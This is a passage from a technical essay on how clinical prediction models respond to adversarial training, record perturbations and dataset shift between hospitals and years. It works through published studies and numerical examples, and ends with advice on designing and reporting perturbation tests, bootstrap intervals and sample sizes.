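Adversarial training lowered STG's robust accuracy in Simonetto and colleagues' results, although they write that it improves robust accuracy in all cases. Their summary table understates the fall because it lists STG's robust accuracy before adversarial training as 50.3%, the same as VIME's, while their detailed results and the earlier CAA paper give 63.8%.

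They also found that, after adversarial training, models that recognised more of the critical class without an attack tended to recognise more of it under attack, with a correlation of 0.79 in intensive care. The number of flagged patients could also explain this correlation, which they present as a link between accuracy and robustness. A model that flags more patients will usually do better on both measures, even if it ranks patients no better.

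Extra training data helped most when combined with adversarial training. On the loan data, VIME recognised 2.4% of bad loans under attack after ordinary training. Adding synthetic loans from the TVAE generator lowered this to 0.7%, and adversarial training alone raised it to 10.4%. Using both raised it to 66.1%, while the share of loans flagged rose only from about 42% to 45%.

The gains were much smaller in intensive care. TVAE data raised RLN's result from 60.9% to 62.1% with ordinary training, and from 66.6% to 71.1% with adversarial training. No generator was best everywhere. In the comparison with adversarial training, Cutmix came first most often, but in only 7 of 20 cases. Cutmix combines half the features of one row with half the features of another row from the same class. For TabTransformer in intensive care, it lowered the result from 65.1% to 50.8%.

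These methods can be used only if the hospital or its supplier can retrain the model. Hospitals don't train tabular foundation models, so either the developer would have to include adversarial examples in pretraining or someone would have to fine-tune the model.

### Would adversarial training lower a flip rate?

These studies don't compare flip rates under ordinary noise before and after adversarial training. He et al. tested random noise but did not train any models adversarially, while Simonetto et al. trained models adversarially but tested them with attacks.

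In Robey and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 images, small random changes lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy much less than the standard network's, so adversarial training probably made the network less sensitive to noise.

For a linear model, we can work out what to expect. With weights wⱼ on standardised features, an ℓ∞ adversary can move z by

ε × Σ|wⱼ|

while independent noise with a standard deviation of σ in each feature moves z by a random amount with a standard deviation of

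σ × √(Σwⱼ²)

Adversarial training penalises the first quantity, but the flip rate depends on the second, compared with how widely z varies between patients.

If the features are independent, z has a standard deviation of √(Σwⱼ²) across patients. The noise in z is then σ times as large as this spread, whatever the weights are. If z is also normally distributed and the hospital flags the same share of patients before and after adversarial training, the model's flip rate will not change.

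The flip rate can still fall if the hospital keeps the same threshold. Suppose 11% of patients have the event, z has a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.1. At a threshold of 0.20, the model flags 13% of patients and has a PFR of about 1.7%. If adversarial training halves all the weights and the average risk stays about the same, the model flags only 5% and the PFR drops to 0.8%. If the hospital then lowers the threshold to phone 13% of patients again, the PFR returns to 1.7%.

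When features are correlated, adversarial training can raise the flip rate. Suppose two kidney tests have a correlation of 0.8, and σ and ε are both 0.1.

| Weights | Spread of z between patients | Noise relative to the spread | ℓ∞ adversary relative to the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on each test | 1.90 | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| 1 on the first test only | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

An ℓ∞ adversary does slightly less damage to the model that uses one test than to the model that uses both, so adversarial training gives the developer a reason to drop a test. But because errors in the two tests partly cancel, a model with only one would have about a third more flips from noise. Adversarial training may still keep both tests if each adds information, since it also has to fit the outcomes.

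Adding noise to the training data is a more direct way to lower the flip rate. In a linear model trained on squared error, it adds σ² × Σwⱼ² to the average loss, which favors spreading the weights over correlated tests. Training against an ℓ2 adversary has a similar effect, because that adversary can move z by up to ε × √(Σwⱼ²).

Adversarial training doesn't prepare a model for a lost diagnosis code unless the perturbation set includes that change. If the adversary can alter laboratory results but not codes, training penalises only the weights on the laboratory results, and the model may rely more on the codes. In the earlier ten-patient example, losing the diabetes code lowered patient 2's score from 0.310 to 0.231, and the patient kept the flag. If adversarial training raised the weight on that code from 0.40 to 0.60 and left the patient's original score unchanged, losing the code would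 lower the score to 0.198, and the patient would lose the flag and no longer get a call.

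## Does stability under perturbation carry over to a new hospital or a later year?

Almost all clinical models are subject to dataset shift, which is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to, though few are ever attacked by an adversary. Dataset shift can occur when a hospital buys new software, merges with a rural clinic or changes how it treats a disease. Whether a low flip rate offers any protection depends on which part of the data changes.

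### Three things that can change

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, sort the causes of shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. These categories help a hospital notice that something has changed. For judging a flip rate, it is more useful to sort changes by whether they affect how staff record patients, which patients come, or how often patients with the same record have the event. The table does this for three of the letter's examples.

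| Example | What changes | What a flip rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital switches from ICD-9 to ICD-10 | How staff record the same patients | Which decisions change, if the perturbation matches the switch |
| An urban hospital takes over rural practices | The mix of patients | The flip rate in the new mix, after reweighting |
| Statins lower the risk of heart disease | The link between record and outcome | Nothing |

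In the first case, the flip rate measures the effect directly. If the perturbation changes each row the way the new coding system will, the flip rate is the share of decisions that the switch will change, and accuracy can't change by more than that.

If the mix of patients changes, a tester can recompute the PFR from the old data by giving each patient a weight:

PFR at the new hospital = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × |d(xᵢ) − d(φ(xᵢ))|

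Here w(x) is how common the row x is at the new hospital, divided by how common it is at the old one. In an earlier example, losing the diabetes code flipped the prediction for 7.5% of patients with diabetes. Patients with diabetes made up a fifth of the population, so the PFR was 1.5%. At a hospital where 40% of patients have diabetes, each of them gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2 and everyone else gets a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so the PFR doubles to 3%. This assumes that patients with diabetes have similar scores at both hospitals. Reweighting also can't predict the flip rate among children from the data of a hospital that treats only adults, because that data has no children to reweight.

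If the link between patients' records and their outcomes changes but the records don't, the flip rate stays the same however badly the model fails. Suppose an emergency department's model gives patients with a fever a 75% risk of bacterial infection and everyone else a 5% risk. The threshold is 20%, so the model flags everyone with a fever. The next year, a new virus causes most of the fevers, but the 1,000 patient records look the same as before, so the flip rate doesn't change.

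| | Patients | Flagged | Bacterial infections, first year | Bacterial infections, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 400 | Yes | 300 | 40 |
| No fever | 600 | No | 30 | 30 |

In the first year the model classifies 300 + 570 patients correctly, an accuracy of 87%. In the second it classifies 40 + 570 correctly, or 61%. Only 10% of the patients with a fever now have a bacterial infection, so by the department's threshold the model should flag none of them. If the tester raises or lowers every temperature by 0.1 °C and no patient's temperature is within 0.1 °C of the cut-off for fever, the PFR is zero in both years. The limit on changes in accuracy doesn't apply here, because it assumes the outcomes stay the same.

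These three kinds of shift are harder to tell apart in real data. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that different equipment, laboratory tests or cut-off points can change how strongly a feature predicts the outcome. With the new creatinine test in the earlier example, patients with a recorded value of 1.2 have the same kidney function as patients with a value of 1.4 on the old test, so more of them return to hospital than patients with a recorded 1.2 did before. An analyst who sees only the new data would conclude that the link between creatinine and readmission has changed. To find the real cause, the laboratory has to measure the same samples with both tests.

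One cause can also produce several kinds of shift at once. Finlayson and colleagues mention that the way insurers pay for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, has increased the number of documented cases. This increase changes a feature in a model that predicts death, but it may change the outcome itself in a model that predicts sepsis.

It is hard to say which kind of shift is most common in clinical tables. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) describes shift in tabular data as little studied, with few benchmarks. The medical cases below include all three kinds.

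### A new record system

In 2008, the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center switched their record system from CareVue to MetaVision. Every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

These records are part of the public MIMIC-III dataset, which hides the real dates to protect patients. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, got permission to use the year of each stay. They predicted deaths in intensive care from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays. For each test year, they retrained each model on all earlier years.

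The models received the data in several forms. The raw form had a separate column for each of 181 item codes, so the old columns emptied when the system changed. The grouped form combined the codes, based on clinical knowledge, into 68 concepts such as heart rate or blood glucose, with common units. In the table, the largest fall is the difference between the first test year and the worst later year. GRU-D is a neural network designed to handle missing measurements.

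| Model | Average AUROC, raw | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest fall, raw | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping the codes removed between 41% (LSTM) and 92% (logistic regression) of the largest fall, so a large part of it came from how the hospital recorded its patients. The rest could come from real changes in patients or care, from imperfect groups, or from chance, because each figure is the worst of several years. Annual retraining did not solve the problem. With raw data, only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new records. The usual test, on a random split of the stays, would also have hidden the problem. Nestor and colleagues' random forest scored 0.82 on the raw data in that test,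 but averaged 0.76 on future years.

A perturbation test could probably have predicted this failure. In 2007, a tester with a list of the new codes could have emptied every column that MetaVision would not fill and rerun the model. The flip rate would have measured how many decisions depended on those columns. The tester would also have known which of the 2007 patients had died, so the same altered rows would have given an estimate of the new AUROC. But the test would have had to imitate this particular switch. Bellibatlu and colleagues perturbed their synthetic patients with random noise and slightly higher ages, which leave every column filled and would not have revealed the problem.

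### The same patients, measured differently

A new hospital may also use the same codes but measure patients in a different way. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe such differences with a simple formula:

W = ψ + θX + ε

X is the value one hospital would record, and W is the value the other would record for the same patient. ψ is a constant shift, θ is a proportional shift, and ε is random error. The creatinine test that reads 0.2 mg/dL too low has ψ = −0.2, θ = 1 and no random error.

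All three can also differ between patients who go on to have the event and those who don't. For example, once a hospital starts using a model, doctors may weigh the patients they worry about and ask everyone else for their weight. A perturbation that follows the same rule for every patient doesn't reproduce this difference.

Random error does little harm if the training data contained the same amount of it, because the weight the model gives the value already accounts for the error. Problems arise when the amount increases or decreases. Adding noise to a row imitates a move to a less precise laboratory. A move to a more precise laboratory can also spoil a model's calibration, because a model trained on noisy values gives the more precise ones too little weight. A tester can't imitate that move by adding noise.

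In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) used pairs of real measurements from the same patients. They studied nine differences in measurement, such as using the maximum or the mean diameter of an ovarian tumour, or measuring a pregnancy hormone in blood or in urine. For each pair, they built a model with one measurement and applied it with the other, then did the reverse.

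In the two large datasets, with 5,914 and 19,866 patients, every switch changed AUROC by less than 0.01. Calibration worsened much more. One model predicted an inherited risk of cancer partly from the number of relatives with colorectal cancer. When the researchers counted first- and second-degree relatives to build the model but only first-degree relatives to apply it, it underestimated risk by an average of 0.41 in log-odds. With an error of that size, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has an actual risk of about 27%.

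The largest effects came from switching between blood and urine, which raised or lowered AUROC by 0.08. That dataset had only 75 patients, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

For most pairs, a model built and applied with the cheaper measurement did about as well as one that used the better measurement throughout. Performance suffered more from building a model with one measurement and applying it with the other than from the quality of either measurement. Luijken and colleagues report calibration and AUROC, but the same data could also be used to calculate a true PFR for each switch, without guessing what the perturbation should look like.

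Hospitals rarely have such pairs before they introduce a model. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) therefore proposes simulating the expected difference. The tester picks a feature that the new setting will measure differently, looks up published values for ψ, θ and the random error, uses them to alter the feature in an existing dataset, and recalculates the model's performance. This is very close to a perturbation test, but it uses the patients' outcomes and doesn't count flips.

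Their example is a model for the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes, which they tested on data from 15,464 people in a Japanese health screening programme. The screening staff measured height and weight, but patients using the model might report their own. Based on earlier studies, the simulation lowered BMI by up to 1 point and then by up to a further 10%, and added random error with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points. AUROC and overall accuracy hardly changed, but calibration got worse, and in extreme cases the predicted risks were about 1.5 times too high. The overestimate is puzzling, because a BMI that is too low should make the predicted risk too low if risk rises with BMI. They still expect few decisions to change, because the average predicted risk was only about 1%.

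### Failures that a perturbation test would have missed

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis warning model from the software company Epic because the model was raising too many false alarms. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, the COVID-19 pandemic had changed which patients came in and altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The fever example above is a simplified version of this case. A perturbation test in 2019 could not have predicted the problem, because nothing was wrong with the records. Someone who expected more patients with a fever could have reweighted the old data, but it contained no patients whose fever came from the new virus.

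Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a separate validation of the Epic model by Wong and colleagues in 2021, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. An alarm that went off at random in 18% of stays would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model's 33% was less than twice as good as chance. (Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023.)

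Bellibatlu and colleagues use this as their main example of a failure that testing before deployment should have caught. But a flip rate doesn't use outcomes, so a model that misses two thirds of sepsis cases can still have an excellent PSS. Comparing the alerts with actual sepsis cases revealed the problem. The figures also don't show which kind of shift was responsible, or whether shift was the main cause.

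A more recent example is a test of a model that predicts postpartum haemorrhage, severe bleeding after childbirth. In *External Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage*, Kovacheva and colleagues (2025) applied an existing model to 87,662 deliveries at eight hospitals in the northeastern United States between 2015 and 2024. Haemorrhage occurred in 7.7% of deliveries, and the model's AUROC was only 0.60. The researchers then trained a new model on their own data, using the same features and XGBoost, the best method in the original study. The new model's AUROC was 0.75.

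The same features could therefore still predict who would bleed, but the way the original model combined them no longer fitted. A different mix of patients probably doesn't explain this alone, because refitting would have gained little if the original model had been accurate for each type of patient. The remaining explanations are a change in how the hospitals record the features, a change in the link between the features and haemorrhage, or both.

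A matched perturbation test could have predicted only the part that came from recording. Care for bleeding has also changed, and many hospitals now measure blood loss instead of estimating it, which affects who counts as having a haemorrhage. Changing the data in a woman's row from before the birth can't reproduce a change in how the outcome is defined.

The refitted model still overestimated the risk, which is unusual for a model trained on local data. The training method may be the reason, since some developers give rare events extra weight, which raises all the predicted risks.

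Bellibatlu and colleagues cite the haemorrhage study as evidence that external validation is not enough and that hospitals also need a test of encoding stability. The study is better evidence for external validation, which found the problem. The study doesn't show that an encoding test would have found it.

### Searching for a harmful shift in existing data

External validation requires data from another hospital, which can be expensive or impossible to get. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) instead searches the existing test data for a group of patients on whom the model does badly, and treats that group as a possible future population.

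The tester first chooses which variables must keep their distribution, such as age and disease, and which may change, such as whether a doctor orders a blood test. The tester also chooses the size of the group as a share of all patients. The method then finds the group of that size with the highest average error in which the fixed variables have the same distribution as in the full data.

For example, suppose a hospital has 900 healthy patients and 100 sick ones. The next table shows how often a diagnostic model is wrong about them.

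| | Tested | Error if tested | Not tested | Error if not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90 | 30% | 810 | 5% |
| Sick | 60 | 20% | 40 | 60% |

The overall error is 10.4%. With disease as the fixed variable, the worst 40% must contain 360 healthy and 40 sick patients. These are all 90 healthy patients who had the test, 270 healthy patients who didn't, and the 40 sick patients who didn't. The model is wrong about 27 + 13.5 + 24 = 64.5 of these 400 on average, an error of 16.1%. If disease were not fixed, a quarter of the group would be sick and the error would be 18.4%, which would mix up a change in testing with a change in how many people are ill.

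Real data have too many variables for such a simple count. Subbaswamy and colleagues train one algorithm to predict the model's error from the chosen variables and another to find the cut-off for the worst patients among those with similar fixed variables. They apply both algorithms to patients whose data were not used to train them, then correct the final estimate for mistakes in the predictions.

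The method was tested on a random forest that diagnoses sepsis in emergency departments. The data came from 278,947 visits to one hospital, and the evaluation used 10,000 held-out patients. Doctors at that hospital ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients and a similar rate of sepsis, doctors ordered it for 23%.

At the first hospital, the 39% of patients for whom the model was least accurate also had a testing rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy in this group was about the same as its real accuracy at the second hospital, so the method predicted the effect of changing hospitals using only the first hospital's patients and the second's testing rate. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the model did worst where doctors tested patients widely instead of selecting those who seemed ill.

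This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one pair of hospitals. Only 2.1% of the patients at the first hospital had sepsis, so accuracy can barely change even when the number of missed cases changes a lot. The close match is also partly luck, because the method estimates the worst performance at a given testing rate, and the model could easily have done better than that at the second hospital.

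The method uses outcomes, so unlike a perturbation test, it can find a group in which a medical test result means something different. But it can only reuse patients who are already in the data. If every diagnosis code changes, none of those patients has the new codes, so the method can't show the effect. A perturbation test can create rows with the new codes, but to imitate more frequent blood tests, the tester has to invent results for patients who never had one.

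The worst group can also be unrealistic. In the example, the worst 40% contains no sick patients who had the test. If the tester asks for the worst 10%, the method picks 90 healthy patients who had the test and 10 sick patients who didn't. The error in this group is 33%, but no hospital tests only healthy people.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, raise this objection and propose a method that gives the tester more control. The tester writes down how a probability may change and by how much. For blood tests, the rule could be

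log-odds of a test = current log-odds + δ₀ for healthy patients, or + δ₁ for sick patients

with limits on δ₀ and δ₁. The method looks for the values within those limits that make the model's average loss highest. In the example, if neither δ can exceed 1 in size, the worst case is more testing of healthy patients and less testing of sick ones:

| Population | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Error |
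|---|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 10% | 60% | 10.4% |
| Worst case with both δ limited to 1 | 23% | 36% | 14.3% |
| Worst 40% | 25% | 0% | 16.1% |
| Worst 10% | 100% | 0% | 33.0% |

The second row describes a badly run but plausible hospital. A tester who finds even this too harsh can require δ₀ and δ₁ to be equal, so that the rate of testing rises or falls for everyone.

Reweighting can again estimate the loss under a given δ. Each patient's weight is the new probability of their testing status divided by the old one, so a healthy patient who had the test would get 0.23/0.10 = 2.3. With many variables, a few patients can get enormous weights and dominate the result. Thams and colleagues therefore also use an approximation for small shifts, based on the slope and curvature of the loss at δ = 0. Both can be estimated from the current data without weights. The slope, for instance, depends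 on whether the model's loss is higher or lower for tested patients than for untested ones with the same disease status. A standard algorithm can then find the worst δ quickly, even with many variables.

Thams and colleagues' medical example is a simulation in which half the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. A small rise in testing for everyone made the model slightly better, a large rise made it worse, and a fall did more damage than a rise of the same size. In the larger experiment, which used artificial pictures of faces, the approximation found shifts that lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a search based on weights. Neither experiment shows how well the method predicts performance at a real hospital. They also warn that the result will be too optimistic if the tester leaves out a change that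 matters.

### Adversarial training and nearby populations

Adversarial training changes individual rows, while dataset shift changes a whole population. In 2017 Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi connected the two by measuring the distance between populations as a transport cost. This is the smallest average distance that the patients' rows would have to move to turn one population into the other. The highest average loss over all populations within a distance ρ is then

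min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + average over patients of max over x′ [ L(x′, y) − γ × c(x, x′) ] }

where c(x, x′) is the cost of moving a row from x to x′. The inner maximum is an adversarial attack with a price. The adversary can move a row as far as it likes but pays γ for each unit of cost. Training on the rows that this attack finds therefore also protects the model against nearby populations. For a smooth loss and a high enough price, the attack is easy to solve, and the developer gets an upper limit on the average loss over those populations. Tree models don't qualify, because their scores jump.

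In this version, the adversary's limit applies to the average change across all patients. Suppose a model uses a single standardised feature and flags ten patients. Four of them are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 above the cut-off, and the other six are more than 1 above it. An ordinary adversary, who can move each patient's value by up to 0.1, can remove one flag. If the limit of 0.1 applies only to the average, the adversary can move the ten values by a total of 1.0. Removing four flags takes just over 0.95, so it is within the limit.

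But a small distance in this sense need not correspond to a small change at a hospital. A single outdated list of codes can make software lose the diabetes code of one patient in five. That column then moves by 2.5 standard deviations for each of those patients, or 0.5 on average over all patients, which is five times the limit in the example. The limit also allows populations in which only the patients just above the threshold get lower results, which a new laboratory or record system is unlikely to produce.

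A guarantee over nearby populations may not cover changes in how the outcome depends on the record. In the formula above, the adversary can change the features but not the outcome. In the fever example, the features of all 1,000 rows stayed the same, so the distance between the two years' features was zero, yet accuracy fell by 26 points. The guarantee would not cover the second year, however large the distance limit.

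Subbaswamy and colleagues mention that transport distances have an advantage over their own method because they allow the new population to contain rows that the old one lacked. They add that the calculations are difficult and often require restrictions on the loss or the transport cost. A developer could in principle define the transport cost so that losing a diagnosis code counts as a small change and forging a blood test counts as a large one. Small distances would then correspond to plausible changes, but the developer would need to know which changes are plausible, just as a tester does when choosing perturbations.

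### Do stable models travel better?

The most direct test would be to measure the flip rates of many models at the hospitals that developed them, then check whether the models with low flip rates lose less performance elsewhere. Each of the studies above did only half of this. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured flip rates, but on held-out patients from the same datasets they used for training. Nestor and colleagues tested models on later years, and Kovacheva and colleagues tested one at other hospitals, but neither team reports flip rates.

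The closest evidence is indirect. The two-hospital sepsis experiment suggests that a test designed around a specific change can predict the effect of that change. The kidney injury models of D'Amour and colleagues responded differently to altered records despite similar results on ordinary test data, so a perturbation test adds information. But the models that performed best on the altered records might not have performed best at a real second hospital.

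A study of this question would need many models and many hospitals. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) examines how a clinical model's AUROC varies from one external validation to the next. With only one new hospital per model, that variation could easily hide a real relationship between flip rate and AUROC or create a false one.

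The researchers would also have to choose the thresholds carefully. If a model's predictions rarely flip at one hospital only because few patients there score near the threshold, they may flip much more often at a hospital with sicker patients.

Even a strong correlation would not mean that developers should aim for the lowest possible flip rate. Thams and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores blood tests and uses only age. A new testing policy can't affect this model, but it may do worse at every hospital than a less stable model because it lacks the information in the tests.

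## How should a perturbation test be designed and reported?

A hospital that tests its readmission model should choose the threshold, the perturbations and the number of repetitions before it runs the test. A tester who sees the results first can usually find a threshold or a few mild extra perturbations that bring the PSS below the limit.

### The threshold and the battery

The threshold should be one that doctors use or plan to use. Yusufujiang and colleagues set theirs at 2% because a missed blood clot can be fatal. Their three models with an AUROC of 0.84 behaved very differently at that threshold:

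| Model | Patients with a clot, flagged | Patients without a clot, not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 98% | 31% |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 82% | 75% |

The second model flags everyone, so its decisions can flip only if a perturbation pushes a score below 2%. It would look stable in many tests, so a report should give the share of patients flagged next to each flip rate. The tester should also check calibration near the threshold. The neural network gave some patients a risk below 2%, but 5% of them had a clot.

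The best source for the battery is the hospital's own list of past and planned changes, such as a coding update, a new creatinine test or an export that rounds ages. The tester should note whose records each change affects and how often it is likely to happen. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that PSS values from different sites are comparable only if the battery reflects real coding changes at the site that will use the model.

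A survey can also drop questions. In 2024, a large American telephone health survey removed high blood pressure, cholesterol and sleep from its core questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues trained a new heart disease model without them and got an AUROC of 0.767. Their model from another 2024 survey, which included blood pressure, reached 0.836. To test an existing model for the same change, a tester could empty those three columns and count how many predictions flip.

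### Repeated draws and repeated patients

Unlike recoding, random noise can give a different result each time. Suppose 10% of patients are so close to the threshold that noise flips each of their predictions half the time, and no other predictions ever flip. The true PFR is then 5%. With 2,000 patients, the estimate from a single draw of the noise has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.49 percentage points. Averaging 100 draws lowers it to 0.34. More draws hardly help, because the remaining error comes from which patients are in the test set.

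Repeated draws also show which patients' predictions are at risk of flipping. A single draw would flip the predictions for about 100 of the 200 patients near the threshold, so the tester would miss the rest. After 100 draws, the tester can identify all 200.

If a patient has several hospital stays, the decisions for those stays are likely to flip together. A confidence interval calculated as if each stay came from a different patient is then too narrow. If every patient has two stays and the correlation between their flips is 0.5, 2,000 stays contain as much information as 1,333 independent ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who resampled single stays in the Diabetes 130 data, advise others to resample whole patients, so that all of a patient's stays enter or leave the sample together. Fazilati and colleagues also recommend keeping each patient's records together when dividing data for training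 and testing. Otherwise, a model may be tested on patients whose records were used to train it.

### What belongs in the report

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 2,000 patients and flags 260 of them at a threshold of 0.20. The results could look like this:

| | Lost diabetes codes | Rounded ages | Noise in creatinine (mean of 100 draws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows changed | 400 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
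| Patients who lose their flag | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Patients who gain a flag | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| PFR | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Flip rate among changed rows | 7.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Harmful flips | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Corrective flips | 23 | 8 | 9 |

The PSS is 1.1% and the highest flip rate is 1.5%, both far below 5%. But when the diabetes codes are missing, 30 of the 260 patients on the nurse's list, more than one in nine, no longer get a call. The report should also express lost flags as a share of the flagged patients. It should give the number of patients whose prediction flips at least once, since the same patient may be counted in more than one column.

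Flip rates by age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis can reveal a problem that affects only one group. Bellibatlu and colleagues compare AUROC and calibration between groups, but not flip rates, and they do not count groups of fewer than 30 patients towards the verdict. The same caution makes sense for flip rates, because even if no predictions flip in a group of 30 patients, the true rate could be almost 10%.

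### Intervals and verdicts

The verdicts in RISED depend on resampling the test patients, a method called the bootstrap. A simple 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled results. Bellibatlu and colleagues use a version called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), because simple intervals are often too narrow for measures close to 0 or 1. It replaces the two percentiles with

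Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

Here z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper end, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The bias correction, z₀, depends on how many resampled results fall below the original one. The acceleration, a, reflects how the standard error changes with the true value, and the software estimates it by leaving out one patient at a time. If both are zero, the percentiles stay at 2.5 and 97.5. If z₀ is 0.1 and a is 0.02, they move to about 4.5 and 98.8.

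The bootstrap fails if no patient flips, because every resample also has zero flips and the interval has no width. A tester can instead use 3/n as an approximate upper limit, which is 0.15% for 2,000 patients.

As with the PSS, a model clearly passes or fails only if the whole interval is on one side of the limit. RISED applies eight tests that can block a model, including the PSS and the rank correlation. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound model would fail at least one 34% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The software sorts the eight p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, until one exceeds its threshold.

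This correction protects developers from false failures. It isn't needed to protect patients from false passes, because a model has to pass all eight tests, and each extra test makes a false pass less likely.

The published p-values contain an error. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. A small p-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. For the PSS, the stated null hypothesis is that the score is at least 0.05, and the reported p-value is below 0.001. That would indicate a PSS below 0.05, which is a pass, but the reported verdict is "fail". The measured PSS was 0.064, so the p-value for the stated hypothesis should be close to 1. The reported value fits the opposite hypothesis, that the PSS is at most 0.05.

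The largest TFR has the same problem. For the rank correlation, the hypothesis, p-value and verdict agree, so a p-value below 0.001 means "fail" in some rows of the table and "pass" in others. The near-threshold share was 3.6%, far below its limit of 15%, so its p-value should be almost 0 or almost 1, depending on the direction of the test, but the reported value is 0.43.

The model still fails, because its whole PSS interval is above 0.05. But a hospital that copies the method should make instability the null hypothesis, so that the developer has to provide evidence of stability. If the null hypothesis is that the model is stable, a very small test will rarely find a problem, and someone could mistake that for a pass.

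### How many patients are enough?

Bellibatlu and colleagues write that about 1,500 patients are enough to detect a difference of 0.01 from a PSS of 0.05 with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting it. The standard formula for a single flip rate gives a larger number:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × p(1 − p)/d²

With p = 0.05, d = 0.01, z_α = 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and z_β = 0.842 for 80% power, n is about 2,900. The stricter rule based on a 95% interval uses 1.96 instead of 1.645, which raises n to about 3,700. With 1,500 patients, the power is only about 55% for the one-sided test and 43% for the interval rule.

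Averaging over several perturbations can reduce the number of patients needed, but only if the perturbations flip different patients. With four perturbations that each have a flip rate of 5%, the one-sided test needs about 730 patients if the flips are independent, and still needs 2,900 if the same patients flip every time.

The overlap seems to have been small in the synthetic cohort, where the interval for the PSS was about ±0.6 percentage points, compared with ±1.1 for a single flip rate of the same size. By that measure, 1,500 patients would have been roughly enough. A hospital can't assume this in advance, and it needs the larger number anyway if it wants to judge each flip rate separately.

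A test needs fewer patients if the true flip rate is far from the limit. For example, if the true rate is 1%, about 120 patients are usually enough to show that it is below 5%.

### Who bears the cost of a flip?

The 5% limit is a convention, and its consequences depend on the clinic. At a hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year, it allows a perturbation to change 500 decisions. Suppose all 500 are patients just above the threshold of 0.20 who lose their phone call. About 100 of them would have returned to hospital. By the hospital's weighting, avoiding the unnecessary calls makes up for missing these patients, but the nurse saves time while the 100 patients bear the harm. If the perturbation instead adds 500 patients to the call list, the nurse has less time for everyone else on it.

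At the 2% threshold for blood clots, if 500 patients lost their flags, about ten of them would have a clot, and some of those ten could die. The same 5% limit would apply.

A hospital could instead start from the harm it is willing to accept. If it accepts losing at most ten useful calls a year to coding errors, and one in five lost flags would have led to a useful call, it can tolerate 50 lost flags a year. That is 0.5% of its patients, a tenth of the default limit. It could set a different limit for gained flags. It could also set a stricter limit for coding errors than for measurement noise, because it can fix the coding. Patients should have a say in these limits, since they bear most of the harm from lost flags. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a failed test prevents a model's use only if the organisation treats the result as binding.

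### How many decisions flip when a model is merely retrained?

A flip rate of 5% is easier to judge next to the number of decisions that change when developers train the same kind of model again. Miller and Blume measure this with the empirical decision flip rate (eDFR). They train 100 versions of a model and, for each patient, calculate the share of pairs of versions that disagree:

eDFR = 2/(B(B − 1)) × the number of pairs that disagree

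where B is the number of versions. If 30 of the 100 versions flag a patient, 42% of the pairs disagree. The paper gives a range from 0 to 1, but the highest possible value with 100 versions is about 0.51, when half of them flag the patient. Averaged over patients, the eDFR is the share of decisions that one retraining would be expected to change, so a hospital can compare it directly with a PFR.

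The next table shows results from their simulated data. The threshold was about 0.53, and "near" means a true risk between 0.5 and 0.6. The figures for all patients are estimates that assume equal numbers in each of ten risk bands. This assumption is reasonable because evenly spread risks would allow accuracy of up to 75%, and the models reached about 74%.

| What changes | Near, logistic regression | Near, two-layer neural network | All, logistic regression | All, two-layer neural network |
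|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new sample of 500 training patients | 31% | 40% | 7% | 11% |
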